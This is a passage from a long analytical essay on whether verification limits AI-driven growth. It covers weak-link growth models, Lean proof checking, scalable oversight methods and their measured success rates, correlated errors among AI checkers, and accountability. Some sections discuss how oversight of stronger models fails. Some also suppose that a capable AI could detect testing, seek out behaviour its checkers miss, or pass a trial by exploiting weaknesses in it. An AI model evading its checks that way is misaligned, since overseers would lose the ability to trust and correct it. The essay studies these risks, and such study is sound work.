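Y = Z · ( Σ aᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, aᵢ is its importance, and Z covers other sources of productivity. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the frame and wheels of a bicycle. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, so a shortage of any one task limits total output however abundant the others are.

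The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where the exponent inside the brackets is −1. Put the tasks AI will make unlimited in one group, with output V, and the rest in another, with output U. With Z set to 1,

1/Y = a/U + b/V

As V grows without limit, b/V vanishes and output rises to U/a. In a competitive economy, the share of spending that goes to the other tasks is a·Y/U. If s is the share that went to the tasks AI takes over, then a·Y/U equals 1 − s, and the new output is 1/(1 − s) times the old. For any σ below 1, the same steps give

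new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of spending, s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Most of the economy | 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| Nearly all of it | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Free and unlimited software would add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% at the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. The gains become large only when few weak links are left, and they depend heavily on σ. Conversable Economist (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, whereas output would double if σ were 0.5.

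The evidence for a low σ is reasonable but indirect. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labour mostly get figures between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower still, because those figures include the effect of automating new tasks. They also look at the share of income paid for computers, which should fall as computing becomes abundant if σ is below 1. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously.

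The formula probably understates the gains from automating cognitive work, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. AI that did all cognitive labour would free half the workforce, measured by pay. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48%, compared with 19% if they stayed idle. Some of them would do the new jobs less well, so the actual increase is presumably between these two figures.

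The same arithmetic applies to checking. Suppose that checking and energy each take 5% of spending, and σ is 0.5. Free checking would add about 5% to output today. Now suppose AI makes everything except checking and energy unlimited. Output rises tenfold and stops there, with half of all spending going to checking. Making checking free would then double output, but so would making energy free. Checking can therefore become extremely valuable in a weak-link economy, but so can other inputs.

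### How slowly the weak links disappear

These are one-off gains. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti start with its past sources. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet if machines had kept to the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that more capital and labour don't explain) would have been lost. Most of the benefit came from giving fast-improving machines more of the tasks that were holding output back.

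This required knowing what share of tasks machines performed in each decade. They considered using a team of research assistants but gave the job to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, so an influential argument about the limits of AI depends on AI work that would be expensive to verify. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

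In projecting future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that research also consists of tasks that machines can take over. Automation then produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace of US private business as a whole. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income reaches infinity shortly before 2060, which means that the model has stopped describing a real economy. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth instead eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at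 them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

A single number largely separates the two futures. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and approximate it as

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where p is people's own improvement, 0.5% a year, g is the starting growth rate of total output, 3%, and x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth eventually explodes in their central case. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 if machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, as in private business, and about 2 if they take over 4%, as in computers. If σ were 0.5, the slower rate would give a Φ of 1.3. The cautious forecast is therefore close to the edge of an explosive one, although crossing that edge could still take generations.

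The figures are provisional. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gain for 2060 at 19%. The conclusion that growth accelerates slowly has so far stayed the same through the revisions, at least for an economy in which machines improve at their past pace.

### Trials, buildings and habits

In these simulations, the slow tasks are the ones people do, but some steps are slow for other reasons. AI doesn't create land or minerals, as Conversable Economist points out, and politics and organisations change at their own speed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

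Clinical trials are the usual example. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whoever designed the drug. Suppose a drug takes three years to design, seven to test in people, one for the regulator to review and four for doctors to adopt widely. If one AI designed it in a day and another checked the design in a second, the fifteen years would shorten to twelve.

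Delay doesn't necessarily limit output, though. If hospitals can run ten trials at once instead of one, ten times as many drugs reach patients each year after the same wait. A seven-year trial limits output only when patients, doctors or money run short, or when each trial must wait for the results of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues the same about research in general, where more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work and recombine the results. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but probably later than the usual models imply.

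Drug trials are also hard to assign to either view. A trial tests whether a drug works as intended, so it is verification in the broad sense, and Catalini and colleagues would call the wait feedback latency. But the trial would be needed even if no AI had been involved, and more reviewers wouldn't shorten it. Construction is more clearly separate from verification, since pouring concrete doesn't check anything. Regulation is partly verification. A safety inspection verifies a design, while a hearing about who must live next to a new power line settles a conflict that would remain even if everyone agreed the design was sound.

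The slowest step may be getting people to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades, and distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms: a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when most firms use the tool. Even then, firms may need to reorganise before they gain much. A speaker quoted by O'Reilly expects the shift to software custom-built for each client to take decades, and thinks this "has little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement".

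Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated the view but kept its core. With Bommasani, they announced STABL, a nonprofit to study bottlenecks, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and want evidence on whether it might soon improve itself, but still expect the pace to depend on human and organisational change. They now also put more weight on reforming institutions and making society resilient. A reply called *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of the 2025 essay's predictions are already out of date, or soon will be, including those about AI's ability to forecast events and persuade people. This is a serious criticism of the essay's predictions about capability, but it doesn't directly address how quickly a hospital or a bank reorganises.

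Slow adoption can itself result from how much work it takes to check a tool's output. One law firm may leave a research tool unused because its partners are set in their ways, and another because its partners would have to read every case the tool cites. A survey of adoption would count both firms as non-users.

### Will the links stay weak?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim research at whichever step was holding them back. This is probably Coey's strongest point, because weak-link theory itself explains why firms would do so. Scarcity occurs at bottlenecks, as Jones says in slides on the same subject, so they earn high returns. If verification became the bottleneck, companies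 would have good reason to automate it.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, with a supply that grows through investment. That would help only if digital workers could do tasks that machines can't do now, since the model already lets capital replace labour perfectly wherever capital is cheaper. AI may also change the model's deeper parameters. If it helps scientists choose better hypotheses and recombine old results, a given amount of research will produce more ideas than in the past. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

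The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia or running a kindergarten, while Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI or a recent break in the trend. But Bayesian Investor's evidence is largely METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software, so applying the same trend to physical work is an extrapolation.

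Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links, such as energy, no longer involve human labour. That is right if machines can expand the supply of whatever is scarce, as they could by building power plants, but not for things they can't expand or speed up, such as land or a five-year trial.

The most formal challenge is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It describes a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better software, for instance, might help design better chips, which run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, automating all software research and 5%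 of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This condition matters because the two camps disagree about how fast automation will advance. Fully automating software research also means automating the decision about which experiments worked. If people must still check the results, the sector isn't fully automated, and the six-year figure doesn't apply. The simulation therefore assumes that verification in software research is solved, and can't be used to show that it will be.

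### What growth figures can settle

Jones points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario stays within half a percentage point of that rate until 2075, so for decades it would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration. Their fast scenario begins at 4.2% and, if it is right, should be easy to recognise within a few years. One strong quarter wouldn't confirm it, because the model describes sustained growth in income per person, and because building a data center adds to output whether or not anyone gets useful work from it.

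Productivity is a better guide. If output per hour were still growing at about 2% a year in 2030, that would show that machines in general were not improving at the computer industry's pace. Slow growth before then would be much weaker evidence, because the gains may be late. Demirer and colleagues show that the returns to better AI can follow a pattern like the "productivity J-curve", in which gains arrive only after a disappointing start.

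The split of income between workers and owners of capital should eventually provide evidence too. Capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. A further rise would be consistent with the path to full automation, on which capital eventually receives all income, but also with ordinary increases in profits or rents.

None of these figures can show whether firms are held back by a lack of checking or by something else. We would expect modest productivity growth if firms couldn't verify AI work, but also if they couldn't get electricity or hadn't reorganised. Strong growth wouldn't settle the question either, because the verification view allows for a boom in unchecked work.

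### How to tell which step is scarcest

The history of computers' share of income suggests a way to test whether verification is the scarcest step. In a weak-link economy, spending shifts towards whatever is scarce. If that is verification, then as AI spreads, firms should spend a growing share of their budgets on reviewers, testing and audits, and good reviewers' pay should rise faster than electricity prices or the fees of consultants who reorganise offices. Work that is easy to check should also advance faster than similar work that isn't.

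| If the scarcest step is | Finished AI work waits for | What should raise useful output most |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A reviewer or a test result | Better automated tests or more expert reviewers |
| Energy | Nothing, because agents sit idle for lack of power | New power plants and grid connections |
| Clinical trials | Patients and the passage of time | More trial sites, or earlier signs of whether a drug works |
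| Adoption | Customers or managers who haven't changed how they work | Training and reorganisation |

The spending test may miss a dangerous shortage of verification, because firms that ship unread work spend nothing on checking it. Prices are much better evidence of what limits the value firms capture than of what limits safety. To learn what limits safety, investigators would need to follow unchecked work long enough to count its faults, including those that harm people outside the firm. A rise in spending can also mislead if it only reflects a new law that requires more paperwork.

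Experiments would be more convincing than prices. A company could give some teams more reviewers, others more computing power, and a third group time to redesign their work, then compare how much useful, reliable output each group added. Where experiments aren't possible, natural comparisons might work instead. Suppose two kinds of work are about equally easy for AI and need similar amounts of power and reorganisation, but only one is easy to check. If verification is the main limit, that one should progress much further, whereas if both stall, something else is holding them back.

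National accounts can show how much an economy spends on computers, but they can't show how much working time people spend checking the computers' output. The accounts record reviewers' hours as wages, along with everyone else's.

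## The view that AI can do the checking

Optimists expect checking to become cheap along with other skilled work. Their best example is mathematics, where a computer can now confirm proofs that nobody has time to read. In most other fields, their case depends on whether AI can judge work that has no formal standard and whether AI checkers miss the same mistakes as the AI systems that did the work.

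### Progress on work that is hard to check

Todd disputes the common expectation that AI will stall outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where developers can check a model's answers quickly and accurately. Todd argues that people who expect this confuse AI being worse in other fields with AI not improving in them.

Todd's most relevant evidence is a benchmark called LMCA. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gathered more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and had both experts and models score them. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts' for three years, and on that trend the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Scoring an argument is a form of checking, so this result bears directly on whether AI can verify work in addition to doing it.

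Another benchmark measures research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. A model has to work out, for example, how best to fine-tune another model for a task, and it scores well if its experiments use little computing power. Progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. In law, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding benchmark in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them by November.

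Todd's explanation is that how easily a task can be verified is a matter of degree. Developers can use the usual training methods on tasks that take longer to judge, though progress is slower. Some of what a model learns from easily checked tasks also carries over to the rest. Todd thinks four more years of current trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks. More efficient learning algorithms could make this happen sooner, and they are probably easy to verify, since developers can measure whether a new algorithm learns faster.

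This evidence makes it hard to believe that some fixed set of tasks is beyond AI's judgment. But a benchmark needs a way to grade answers, so all of Todd's examples come from work that someone could already grade. LMCA measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether a model has found something the experts missed. None of these benchmarks checks whether a decision turned out to be right ten years later.

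Todd's commercial evidence is weaker. About 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue. People are buying them, but by these figures they earn less than half as much per book as the others, and sales are a poor measure of quality.

### Why checking is often easier than making

Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking a filled-in one takes only a minute or two. The grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and the solution is right if each of these 27 groups contains every digit from 1 to 9. Factoring is similar. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only one multiplication to confirm it.

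Checking work may be easier to hand over to AI than producing it. If so, a cheap, weak model could check the work of an expensive, strong one, and the cost of verification would fall faster than the cost of production.

This works because anyone who says that a solution exists can show it. Showing that something doesn't exist is harder. For example, the filled-in grid doesn't prove that the puzzle has no other solution. To prove that, a checker has to rule out all the alternatives, which is about as much work as solving the puzzle.

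Claims about safety are usually hard to verify because they require showing that no flaw exists. An attacker can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none. Even a program whose only input is a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

Testers can still learn a lot from a small sample if faults are common, but much less if someone has hidden a flaw on purpose. A programmer who makes a program misbehave on a single input can pick one that testers will almost certainly never try. The flaw might take years to find even if it took only a minute to add.

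Slow feedback is one reason a strategy is hard to check. People may also disagree about what counts as success, rivals will react to the plan, and a company can try only one plan at a time.

### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematical proof can make a claim about infinitely many cases as easy to check as a sudoku. Here is a proof that the sum of any two even numbers a and b is even:

1. a = 2k and b = 2m, for some whole numbers k and m (definition of "even")
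2. a + b = 2k + 2m (substitution)
3. 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) (distributive law)
4. a + b is even (definition of "even")

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The most prominent of these languages is Lean. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic and what the author has already proved. If line 3 contained 2(k × m) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. The same rules apply whether the author is a student or an AI system, and neither can avoid justifying a step by calling it clear.

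Writing a formal proof has always been the hard part, because it must include the steps that mathematicians normally leave for readers to fill in. AI has now made this much easier. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days, working largely on its own.

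The proof has 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days, and the reader might not understand any of it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had led a community effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he holds a five-year grant for the work.

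An even larger project followed in October. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a formal version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

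The agents' work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

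These projects are strong evidence against the idea that checking must always take a lot of work. Human referees had missed errors in a celebrated proof, and AI agents found them within a month. The final check in these projects came from a simple program that shares no blind spots with the agents, which avoided the problem of correlated error. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to the Lean compiler.

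It is less clear how far this can spread. In the slides for a talk called *Math 2.0* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao names three features that make mathematics unusually suitable for AI. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, proofs can be checked without physical experiments, and there is a large, high-quality literature to train on. Most other work lacks at least one of these. For example, a programmer can prove that a program sorts a list correctly but can't prove that customers want the list sorted.

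### What a checked proof leaves open

Buzzard explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, that to interpret a formal proof, readers first need to find out what the computer has actually checked.

Buzzard gives an example of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but no one could prove it, so people would notice the mistake. They might not notice a mistake that made the theorem too easy to prove. For instance, if the code covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, the statement would be true and an AI system could prove it with an argument that Fermat already had.

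The statement of a theorem can itself be long. For the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. According to Buzzard, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. An extra entry would be harder to notice, because "every simple group is on this list" would still be true.

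Even so, formal proof has greatly reduced the amount that people need to read. There is about one line of definitions for every 7,700 lines of proof. This supports the optimists, but someone still has to read 5,600 lines of difficult code.

Readers can also overestimate what a formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code proved more, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did. Three of the papers without code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

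The checking software can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired version. One repair can therefore improve the checking of every proof, which is an advantage over human refereeing.

Running a proof again isn't always easy, though. When Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That worked, but it made an outside checker dependent on the company whose work he was checking.

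### Whether anyone has to understand the result

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that checking is only an early stage in making a proof useful. Someone also has to explain it clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and the result eventually has to enter the textbooks. AI is speeding up the discovery and checking of proofs much more than these later stages, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than mathematicians can digest them.

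Unchecked AI work is already accumulating on a small scale. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has received dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they aren't qualified to do so.

Better writing by AI would help, but perhaps less than one might expect. In proofs written by people, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful passage often shows readers where the difficulty lies. Polishing by AI can remove these signs, which makes the proof easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof as incomplete if no one can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

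Many people disagree because they think a correct result is what matters. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment of Tao's that shows the disagreement most clearly. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, and the treatment passes a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics answered that a patient with advanced cancer would of course take the treatment.

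The critics are right that, for a patient, a good trial is a better reason to take a drug than a good explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Hullman replies that understanding matters when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it, and if the treatment then failed, there would be no one to consult. Understanding also helps with cases the trial didn't cover, such as a patient who takes an unusual combination of drugs.

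*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) makes a similar argument about a hypothetical AI design for an enormous fusion power plant. The AI might prove that the plant is safe, but "a theorem can only exist within a model". The proof would assume that certain equations describe the plasma and that the walls can withstand a certain heat. Someone has to judge how well the evidence supports these assumptions, and no formal proof can settle that.

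An optimist can answer that AI could assess this evidence too. Sahai calls this a serious position and accepts that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision. But Sahai still objects that people would be living with enormously important decisions whose reasons no human community understood. This objection would apply even if the AI were always right, so better verification can't resolve it.

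The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. If people want understanding because it catches errors, AI can probably take over more and more of the work. But human time will remain scarce, however easy checking becomes, if people want understanding for its own sake or to keep control of their future. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, is more welcoming of AI proofs than Tao, but doesn't think answers are enough either. Calegari argues that even if AI solved every problem in a major research program, that would not "solve" number theory, just as the periodic table didn't solve chemistry.

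### Checking work that has no formal standard

Most work has nothing like a Lean kernel. Researchers have still proposed several methods, which they call scalable oversight, for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

The best-known proposal is debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or another model. The judge only has to decide which side argued better, not work out the answer.

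A debate between two AIs can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose one AI estimates the cost of a bridge from 1,024 items, and another says the total is too low. The second AI asks for a subtotal for each half of the list and says which half contains the mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about only one item, such as the price of a steel cable. The judge can look up that price without reading the other 1,023 items.

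The method works less well when a disagreement doesn't break down into pieces the judge can settle. A debate about a company's strategy might come down to whether a rival will cut its prices next year, which nobody can look up. The method also fails if neither AI finds a mistake that is there.

Another proposal is a chain of oversight, in which people use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model to oversee the next. Each link has to bridge only a small gap in ability, but every link has to work. If each of five links has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has only a 59% chance. Adding links makes each step easier but also gives the chain more places to fail, so there is an optimal number of links.

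In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with four games between overseers and stronger models. They measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about 10 points in 11 games. They calculated how often chains of oversight would succeed when the strongest model was 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer.

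| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further when the model is even stronger. Debate did much better than the other methods, but even a 52% success rate is far too low for anything dangerous. These figures come from games and from trends that Engels and colleagues fitted to them, so they are at best a rough guide to real oversight. They do suggest that the gap in ability matters a great deal, so developers who kept a trusted overseer close to the level of the model it supervised should have higher success rates. But they would first need a way to know they could trust the overseer.

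### When checkers make the same mistakes

Adding more AI checkers is cheap, but how much it helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If two checkers each miss a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the two checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. If each checker misses 10% of faults (p = 10%), two independent checkers together miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%.

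| Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

A correlated checker is still useful, since even at a correlation of 0.5 the second checker catches almost half of the faults that the first one missed. But a less accurate checker may be more useful if it makes different mistakes. A person who misses 40% of faults, independently of the AI, would reduce the number missed from 100 to 40, while a second AI that misses only 10% would reduce it to 55 at that correlation.

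Adding more copies of the same checker may help very little. If every model of a certain type misses the same 5% of faults, ten or even a thousand of them together will still miss at least 5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their errors overlap. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So a firm that uses one company's AI to check another's may get a less independent check than it expects.

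*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Epoch AI found a related bias in November 2026, when it tried recent models on tasks from its own work. The models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with this bias may reject the better of two answers even if neither contains a mistake, which is a different problem from overlooking a fault.

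These studies do not measure ρ directly. The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Their errors may also overlap more or less when they review a long report than when they answer short questions. The studies are good evidence that the correlation is well above zero, but not that it is high enough to make AI checking useless. Firms can reduce the correlation by combining AI reviewers with automated tests, formal proofs and people, as some software companies already do.

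### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that mathematics itself limits how much AI can verify. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
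- It reasons at a human level, meaning that it has at least some chance of solving every case for which a person can prove the answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan's argument adapts ideas from Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. They start with an AI system A that judges whether computer programs always finish running, and use it to construct a program G. G's input is a program P and a record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always finishes, G runs P on this same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise G stops immediately.

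If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged will finish. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A can never reach that conclusion. If it did, someone could give G its own code along with the record of A's judgment, and G would have to produce an output different from its own output, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on ordinary checking. G is a strange program that depends on the details of A, and no harm results if A gives no answer about it. The definition of accuracy is also so strict that one wrong answer in a trillion violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers, but say their results don't rule out looser versions of these properties that could still be useful in practice.

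In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify in general that an AGI is safe, or that it will stay safe after it modifies itself. The argument rests largely on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AGI as a supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor would need to be just as general and would therefore need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

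These limits apply to methods that must work for every program. No single algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish, but anyone can see that a program will finish if it just counts to ten and stops. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. People could also require an AI system to prove that each change it makes to itself is safe, and they could reject any change without a proof. They would reject some safe changes but wouldn't have to solve the general problem. The hard part would be defining "safe" precisely enough to prove that a change is safe.

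The regress of supervisors is also less of a problem if a supervisor can be simpler than the system it supervises. Lean's kernel can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem even though it could never have found one. AI agents formalised 15,000 pages of group theory in 24 days, although Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove some truths.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that any practical, limited method of checking that doesn't wrongly reject good evidence could keep approving some unsafe system. The argument doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such a system by accident. But these worst cases matter a great deal if a capable AI wants to avoid detection and can recognise when people are testing it, because it might look for exactly the behaviour its checkers would miss.

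## The view that accountability cannot be automated

Even if AI checkers become as good as the optimists hope, bridges will still occasionally collapse, because no inspection covers everything. When one does, people will want someone to explain the collapse, pay for the losses and perhaps give up a licence. On the fourth view, AI can't take over this role by becoming a better engineer, because the role doesn't depend on engineering skill.

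On this view, accountability requires standing, assets and exposure to sanction. Standing means that the law and the people affected recognise a party as the one to call to account. Assets let that party pay compensation. A sanction is something it would rather avoid, such as a fine, a lost licence or prison. A newly qualified doctor has a licence to lose and an employer or insurer to pay claims. An AI system has neither, even if it diagnoses better than any doctor. Its developer can correct it by retraining after a mistake, but that does not settle who should pay for the harm.

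The three purposes of accountability are to compensate victims, to deter people from taking careless risks, and to give decisions legitimacy, since people accept a risky decision more readily if someone with recognised authority made it, will explain it and can lose that authority. An arrangement can serve one of these purposes without the others. A US fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless, but it hardly deters anyone. A fine that a polluter pays to the treasury deters pollution but doesn't compensate the neighbours. A minister's resignation after a train crash doesn't compensate the families, but it may help the public accept how the government runs the railway.

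Compensation is the easiest of the three to automate. Software could pay claims from a fund within seconds, and a legislature could let an AI system own the money. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Deterrence is harder to automate, because a penalty works only on someone who can change what happens next. Developers could build an AI system that tries to avoid fines, but deterrence would then depend on whether the developers had a reason to build it well. Legitimacy depends on what people will accept, which can change. Passengers once expected an operator in every lift and now ride without one, although the building's owner still answers for accidents.

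### How much checking a firm will pay for

Catalini and colleagues are mostly concerned with deterrence. In their model of incentives, each firm that deploys AI agents chooses how much effort, v, to put into checking them. The cost of that effort, κ(v), rises faster and faster. The firm bears only a fraction, ϑ, of the loss that unverified, misaligned work causes society. It therefore stops adding effort when

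κ′(v) = ϑ · (1 − τ) · L_a · ∂s_v/∂V

The left side is the cost of one more unit of checking, and the right side is what that unit saves society multiplied by ϑ, the share of losses the firm bears. As before, τ is alignment, L_a is the amount of agent labour and s_v is the verifiable share. V is the total checking effort of all firms, so ∂s_v/∂V is how much the verifiable share rises when firms check more. A planner who cared about everyone's losses would set ϑ to 1.

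Suppose v units of checking cost v²/2, so the marginal cost is v, and each unit saves society 10. The firm then chooses v = 10ϑ.

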